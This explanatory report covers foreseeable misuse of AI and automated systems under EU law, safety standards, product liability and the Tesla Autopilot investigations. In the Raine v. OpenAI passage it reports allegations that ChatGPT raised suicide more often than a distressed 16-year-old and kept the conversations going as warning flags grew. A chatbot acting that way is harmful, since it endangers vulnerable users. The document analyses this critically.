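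The Act's rules for general-purpose models, the models on which developers build chatbots and other systems, avoid most of these problems. They do not use the concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse, so nobody has to decide whether a terrorist's use of a chatbot departs from its intended purpose. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act links to a model's capabilities and reach. It presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it fail, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. Recital 110 mentions intentional misuse among the sources of these risks, along with offensive cyber capabilities and help in making weapons.

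But this approach covers only large-scale harm. A fake nude picture can ruin one person's life without being a systemic risk, and a small model can produce it. The image generator is usually not a high-risk system, so Article 9 usually does not apply. Until December 2026, the Act had no explicit rule requiring the provider to prevent the generation of such pictures.

### The 2026 ban on certain image generators

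*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Official Journal text of the Digital Omnibus, adds two banned practices to Article 5 of the AI Act. One concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other concerns systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

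The new Article 5(1a), in the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, limits the ban on marketing such a system to two cases:

- Generating or manipulating the material is the system's intended purpose.
- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or functions make this "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the outcome, taking into account reasonably foreseeable misuse, and correct misuse that someone has observed or reported.

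The first case covers "nudification" apps, which people use to undress others in photographs. The second can cover an ordinary photo editor. Suppose a provider sells an editor for fashion photography, and a user asks it to remove the clothes from a picture of a colleague. If such requests work repeatedly with different pictures and the provider has no adequate filter, the provider may not place the editor on the EU market, even if it never wanted such pictures and its terms of use prohibit them. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an explainer from an international network of hotlines, nevertheless stresses that this is not a blanket ban on image generators.

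Recital 12 of the Regulation lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material. This is more lenient than the article, which requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" it. A filter that stops 99 attempts in 100 might satisfy the recital but not the article, at least if users can try again. Under the recital, what counts as a reasonable correction also depends on how the provider released the system, for example as open source. A company that runs its model on its own website can update a filter overnight, but it can't do so for copies that people have already downloaded.

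During the negotiations, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) called for a ban only on systems whose providers neither build in adequate safeguards nor act when misuse occurs. The adopted text appears stricter because it requires safeguards that both prevent the material and correct misuse, so a provider that does only one may still break the law. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Member of the European Parliament, explained the focus on providers to Euronews (2026): "we cannot enforce human behaviour here."

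The rule for users helps to explain that remark. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, the ban on use applies only when a deployer uses the system for the purpose of making such material, so accidents are excluded. The Act's definition of deployer also leaves out personal, non-professional activity, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home is apparently not covered. Criminal law may punish the teenager, but the AI Act's ban can reach only the provider in such a case.

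### How the ban differs from a duty to assess risk

Under Article 9, a provider may sell a high-risk system if the remaining risk is acceptable. The ban applies to AI systems of any risk level, and lawmakers have already decided which outcome is unacceptable. A provider that omits the filter breaks the law, however carefully it documents the danger. If its safeguards are effective but its records are poor, it probably complies, though it may struggle to prove it.

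Under Article 9, foreseeability determines what the provider has to investigate, whereas under the ban it helps determine whether the product is legal. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover. A court or regulator still has to decide which safeguards are "reasonable and adequate". The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027.

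The ban is also the best evidence for the wide reading of foreseeable misuse. Users who ask for intimate images of someone without consent are usually acting in bad faith and often unlawfully, and lawmakers applied the Act's existing term to this conduct. Recital 12 also includes foreseeable circumvention of the safeguards, which is rarely innocent. A defender of the narrow reading could reply that lawmakers mentioned circumvention because the term would not normally cover it. But the definition in Article 3 applies to the whole Act, and it would be strange for the same term to cover malicious users in Article 5 but not in Article 9.

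The European Commission had taken a similar view of the original bans, which cover practices such as harmful manipulation and social scoring. Under its February 2025 guidelines, providers should build in safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse that would amount to a banned practice, as far as is feasible and proportionate. They should also exclude such uses in their terms and give deployers suitable information. The Commission describes these guidelines as non-binding, and the original bans do not mention foreseeable misuse. The 2026 amendment puts a comparable duty into the law, but only for the two kinds of material.

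### Liability when misuse causes damage

A breach of the AI Act can lead to a fine, but the Act does not compensate the victim. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will entitle some victims to compensation. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and one factor in judging this is its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the recitals, this use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a lapse of concentration at a machine or the predictable behaviour of children, and warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe.

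Malicious use will often be unreasonable in this sense, so the Directive is closer to the narrow reading than the AI Act is. However, the person claiming compensation is usually the victim, not the abuser. The manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when someone else's act contributes to damage caused by a defect, but the victim's own fault can reduce or remove it. The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to property and data. Discrimination alone is not covered, so the older applicants whom the recruiter screened out would need another legal basis.

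A US lawsuit shows how a company can cite misuse as a defence. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, Matthew and Maria Raine sue the maker of ChatGPT over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, alleging defective design, failure to warn and negligence, among other claims. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025) reports that OpenAI attributed the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". The company cited terms that require parental consent for teenagers and forbid bypassing safeguards or using the chatbot for self-harm. According to ThePrint's *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen’s death*, OpenAI also said that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

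The family argues that the design itself was unsafe for ordinary consumers and minors. The Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's legal team, says in its *Litigation Case Study* that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times more often than Adam did, and that it continued the conversations while warning flags on his account increased tenfold. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, answered the misuse defence by saying that Adam had used ChatGPT the way OpenAI built it to work.

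The important word in OpenAI's list is "unforeseeable". Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Terms that forbid a use can show OpenAI did not intend it, but they also suggest OpenAI expected some people to try. Whether the defence succeeds will probably depend more on what the company knew about teenagers in distress and what it did about them than on the terms.

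The courts do not appear to have decided this yet. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (1 December 2026) reports that the families are still finding out whether the law can hold the developer responsible.

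## How is foreseeable misuse analysed for an AI system?

Analysts often look for misuse by going through a list of common human behaviours and asking what each could lead to with a particular product. The machinery standard ISO 12100 has such a list, and a draft revision has a separate step for operator behaviour and misuse. The examples below are illustrative.

| Behaviour in ISO 12100 | With a machine | With the ranking tool |
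|---|---|---|
| Lack of concentration | Someone reaches past a guard while talking | A recruiter overlooks a message that 30 files failed to load |
| Taking the easiest way | Someone clears a jam without unplugging the machine | A recruiter reads only the top of the list |
| Pressure to keep the machine running | A worker disables a switch that keeps stopping the line | A manager keeps using the ranking after the job requirements change, because the vacancy closes on Friday |
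| Reflexes when something goes wrong | Someone grabs a falling workpiece | No close counterpart |
| Loss of control | A drill twists out of the user's hand | No close counterpart |
| Behaviour of certain people, such as children | A child plays with the controls | A manager who hires once a year has never had the training |

Inattention, shortcuts and pressure carry over to AI almost unchanged, since they have more to do with people's workload than with the equipment. Reflexes and loss of control are mostly physical, although an AI agent that sends emails by itself can also get out of its user's control. An analyst also has to add some behaviours that the list leaves out, such as trusting the system's judgement too much, using it for a job nobody had in mind, or connecting it to other software.

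The list also gives an analyst no rule for deciding where to stop. Omron, a factory automation manufacturer, sorts accident scenarios for a robot that works beside people by whether an act follows the path of least resistance, for example by saving time or skipping a step. In one scenario, someone tampers with the sensor that signals to the robot that a workpiece is ready. This saves no effort, so Omron attributes it to curiosity or a prank and does not count it as reasonably foreseeable. This test may be sensible in a factory, but it would be a poor one for a public chatbot, which many people try to provoke out of curiosity.

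### Misuse of driver assistance

A car with driver assistance resembles the ranking tool more closely than a shredder does, because a person is supposed to supervise it. The standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, when a system works as its engineers built it but can't handle the situation. According to GlobalSpec's *Road vehicles* (2022), which reproduces the scope of the final draft, the standard divides foreseeable misuse into two kinds:

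- *Direct misuse* could itself lead to hazardous behaviour by the system, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in a town.
- *Indirect misuse* prevents the driver from controlling the hazardous behaviour, as when the driver is asleep and the car fails to brake.

This distinction is useful for AI systems in general. If an employer uses a tool trained on engineers' applications to rank nurses, the tool may rank them badly. If recruiters don't read the applications, the rankings are no worse, but nobody corrects the mistakes. A provider that tests only the accuracy of the rankings will miss the second problem.

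The table of contents in iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles* places the analysis of misuse next to the analysis of weaknesses in sensors and planning algorithms. It also includes functional restrictions among the possible remedies. For instance, a car maker might prevent a function designed for motorways from switching on in a town.

ISO 21448 excludes "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. The final draft's example is a driver who uses a substitute hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. A manufacturer can easily predict this trick, so the exclusion depends on how clearly the driver violates the intended use rather than on whether the violation is foreseeable. If the ranking tool hid each score until the recruiter opened the application, a recruiter might write a script to open every application at once. That looks like feature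 abuse under ISO 21448, but the AI Act's definition has no such exception, so the tool's provider should probably consider the script.

### The draft European standard for AI

The planned standard prEN 18228 applies the product-safety approach to AI systems of all kinds. In the May 2026 draft, which iTeh Standards previews, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. Set criteria for acceptable risk, covering both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse.
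2. Identify the intended purpose, the foreseeable misuse and the characteristics of the system that relate to risk.
3. Identify hazards and the scenarios in which people become exposed to them.
4. Estimate the risks and evaluate them against the criteria.
5. Control the risks in a set order of priority, verify the measures and evaluate the residual risk, including the overall residual risk.
6. Review the process, collect information before and after release, and act on it.

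Testing and foreseeable misuse also have their own clauses. The one on misuse (6.2.2) comes between the clauses on the intended purpose and on the system's characteristics. The draft also defines people as "affected" if the system harms them in intended use or in foreseeable misuse, and it requires the provider to identify vulnerable groups on the same basis. A provider that overlooks a misuse may therefore also overlook people it should have consulted about it.

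The draft changes Guide 51's definition of harm by keeping damage to health, adding interference with fundamental rights, and counting damage to property or the environment only when it can lead to one of those two. Interfering with a right means impairing the protection it provides, and doesn't require any loss. For example, the draft says that accessing another person's data without consent interferes with their privacy even if nothing else happens. By the same logic, a tool that marks down an applicant because of age could cause harm even if the applicant would never have got the job and never finds out.

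This makes risk harder to estimate, because an interference with a right has no obvious equivalent of a cut finger or a broken arm. The draft does not require a numerical measure of severity, and an annex discusses how to set criteria for fundamental rights. Providers must make their criteria objective, but the draft does not specify acceptable levels of risk, so two providers could follow it carefully and still disagree about what number of wrongly rejected applicants is acceptable.

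A note in the draft also lends some support to the wider reading of the Act, under which Article 9 requires providers to reduce the risks of misuse. The note states that checking conformity with the standard includes checking that the overall residual risk is acceptable for both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. Lawmakers dropped misuse from the Act's residual-risk test, but the standard's drafters have in effect put it back.

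The standard, prEN 18228, is not finished. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2026) reports that the drafters finalised a text in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry. The enquiry began in May 2026. The German institute DIN accepted comments until 11 November, and iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date. CEN and CENELEC (2025) have allowed AI standards to skip the usual formal vote if the enquiry has a positive outcome, in which case comments are left for the next version. If prEN 18228 skips the vote, any weaknesses that commenters found in its clause on misuse could remain in the first edition.

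### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to show how an analyst might compare remedies. An employer receives 1,000 applications, 100 of them from well-qualified people. The ranking tool puts 80 of them in its top 200 and the other 20 further down. Reviewers wrongly reject 10% of the well-qualified applicants whose files they read.

If they read every file, as the provider intends, they lose 10 qualified applicants. If they read only the top 200, they never see 20 of the 100 qualified applicants and wrongly reject 8 of the other 80, losing 28 in total. The misuse therefore increases the loss by 18 qualified applicants each time. If *p* is the share of deployments in which it happens, the average loss is 10 + 18*p*.

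| Situation | Share with misuse | Qualified applicants lost, on average |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 50% | 19 |
| Warning in the instructions | 40% | 17.2 |
| Design that discourages the shortcut | 10% | 11.8 |

Without a remedy, misuse accounts for 9 of the 19 losses. The warning prevents 1.8 of those 9 and the design prevents 7.2. The difference comes entirely from the assumption that a design changes behaviour more than a warning does, which is also why design is usually preferred to warnings. A provider would have to test that assumption with real recruiters.

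The provider should also check whether the design creates a new problem. Recruiters who have to open 1,000 files may skim them. If their error rate rose from 10% to about 15.5%, as many qualified applicants would be lost with the design as with the warning. The average also doesn't show which applicants are lost. If most of the 20 qualified people near the bottom are over 50, the misuse may lead to age discrimination as well as bad hiring.

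Another AI system can cause a different misuse. Suppose the employer connects a general-purpose assistant that summarises each application and has access to the ranking tool's scores. It writes more favourable summaries for applicants with high scores. Recruiters read all 1,000 summaries and believe they are checking the ranking, but the summaries partly repeat it. If they now wrongly reject 40% of the qualified people outside the top 200, and still 10% of those inside it, they lose 8 qualified people from each group, or 16 in total. The ranking tool's log might show that someone opened every file, so it would not reveal this misuse.

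### What the Tesla Autopilot investigation found

Tesla's Autopilot provides real evidence about people who stop supervising an automated system. It steers and keeps its distance from the car in front, but the driver has to watch the road all the time. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed an investigation of it in April 2024. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. Investigators set aside 489, for example because the other vehicle was at fault or the data were insufficient. They sorted the other 467 into three groups:

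- In 211 crashes, the Tesla hit something ahead although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.
- In 145, it left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, it left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.

The timing of the crashes shows that many drivers were not paying attention. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could measure this, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. In the 135 incidents with records of the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had still met Tesla's criteria for driver engagement, so the safeguard was not measuring attention.

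NHTSA found that foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes. It blamed weak checks on the driver combined with a system that let the driver do very little, a combination that made Tesla an outlier among manufacturers. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control.

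The investigation looked at crashes, so it can't show how often drivers were inattentive without crashing, and gaps in Tesla's data left the true crash rate uncertain. It is also easier to call a misuse foreseeable after it has killed someone, but Tesla had anticipated inattention. NHTSA's summary of an earlier investigation, which did not identify a defect trend, described a monitor that checked for hands on the wheel and could withdraw Autopilot from drivers who ignored its alerts. Tesla therefore probably failed more in its choice of safeguard than in foresight.

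Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 and changed the software to improve the warnings and controls. NHTSA closed its investigation and immediately opened another into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) counts 20 crashes after the update and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In tests with the camera obscured, NHTSA found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). By January 2026, about 98.8% of the cars had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but this figure doesn't measure whether drivers pay attention.

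Tesla also stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing after the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) found it misleading in December 2025, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports that Tesla ended Autopilot as a product in the United States in January 2026.

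Tesla still sells Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that also requires an attentive driver. In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi urged the government to ensure that manufacturers have adequate safeguards against foreseeable misuse. He cited 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year (Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, 2026). He also asked whether NHTSA had tested the safeguards on drivers who use sunglasses or hats to interfere with the camera. ISO 21448 might exclude such interference as feature abuse.

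The problem extends beyond Tesla. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, examined two fatal crashes from 2024 in which cars using Ford's hands-free system failed to stop for stationary vehicles. NTSB (2026) concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the system contributed to both. It recommended federal guidelines that promote driver engagement "by design" and reduce the risks of complacency and misuse.

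### What providers can learn only after release

These methods don't require a complete list of an AI system's uses, which nobody could write in advance, especially for a general-purpose system. An analyst can make the task manageable by grouping uses by behaviour and consequence. For example, a chatbot provider can predict that many people will rely on a summary without opening the document, even if it can't predict every document they will ask it to summarise. It can then test what happens when the summary is wrong. Grouping won't reveal uses that depend on a capability nobody has noticed yet or on a product that doesn't exist yet.

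Monitoring after release can fill some of these gaps. ISO's practical guidance on machinery recommends reviewing a risk assessment after people have used the machine, and says the same methods can be applied after mishaps. Incident reports can reveal a misuse that nobody thought of, and usage data can show how common a known one is. In the hiring example, a provider could replace the guessed 50% with a measurement by recording how many applications recruiters open before deciding, and could then see whether a new design changes the figure.

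Finding the harm takes more work, because the log doesn't show which unread applicants were qualified. The employer could ask someone to read a random sample of the lower-ranked files. In the invented example, 20 of those 800 files are from qualified people, so a sample of 80 would contain two on average. But the sample would have about a 12% chance of containing none, and the employer might then wrongly conclude that the tool had missed nobody.

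Tesla's crash data was similarly incomplete. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly received data only when an airbag or similar device had deployed, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported US crashes. NTSB's *Highway Investigation Report HIR-26-02* (2026) lists manufacturers' inadequate awareness of crashes among the safety issues with partial automation. Outsiders may have even less information, because federal crash records are partly redacted. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) questions how much the public can learn from them.

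Incident data also can't prevent the first incident, but providers can sometimes act earlier by looking for the misuse itself. A video of a sleeping driver is a warning even if the car arrives safely, and so is a log of a recruiter opening 20 files out of 400. A provider could also run a trial in which a second person reads every application before the employer rejects anyone. But recruiters may be more careful while they know someone is checking, so a trial will probably underestimate how often they take the shortcut later.
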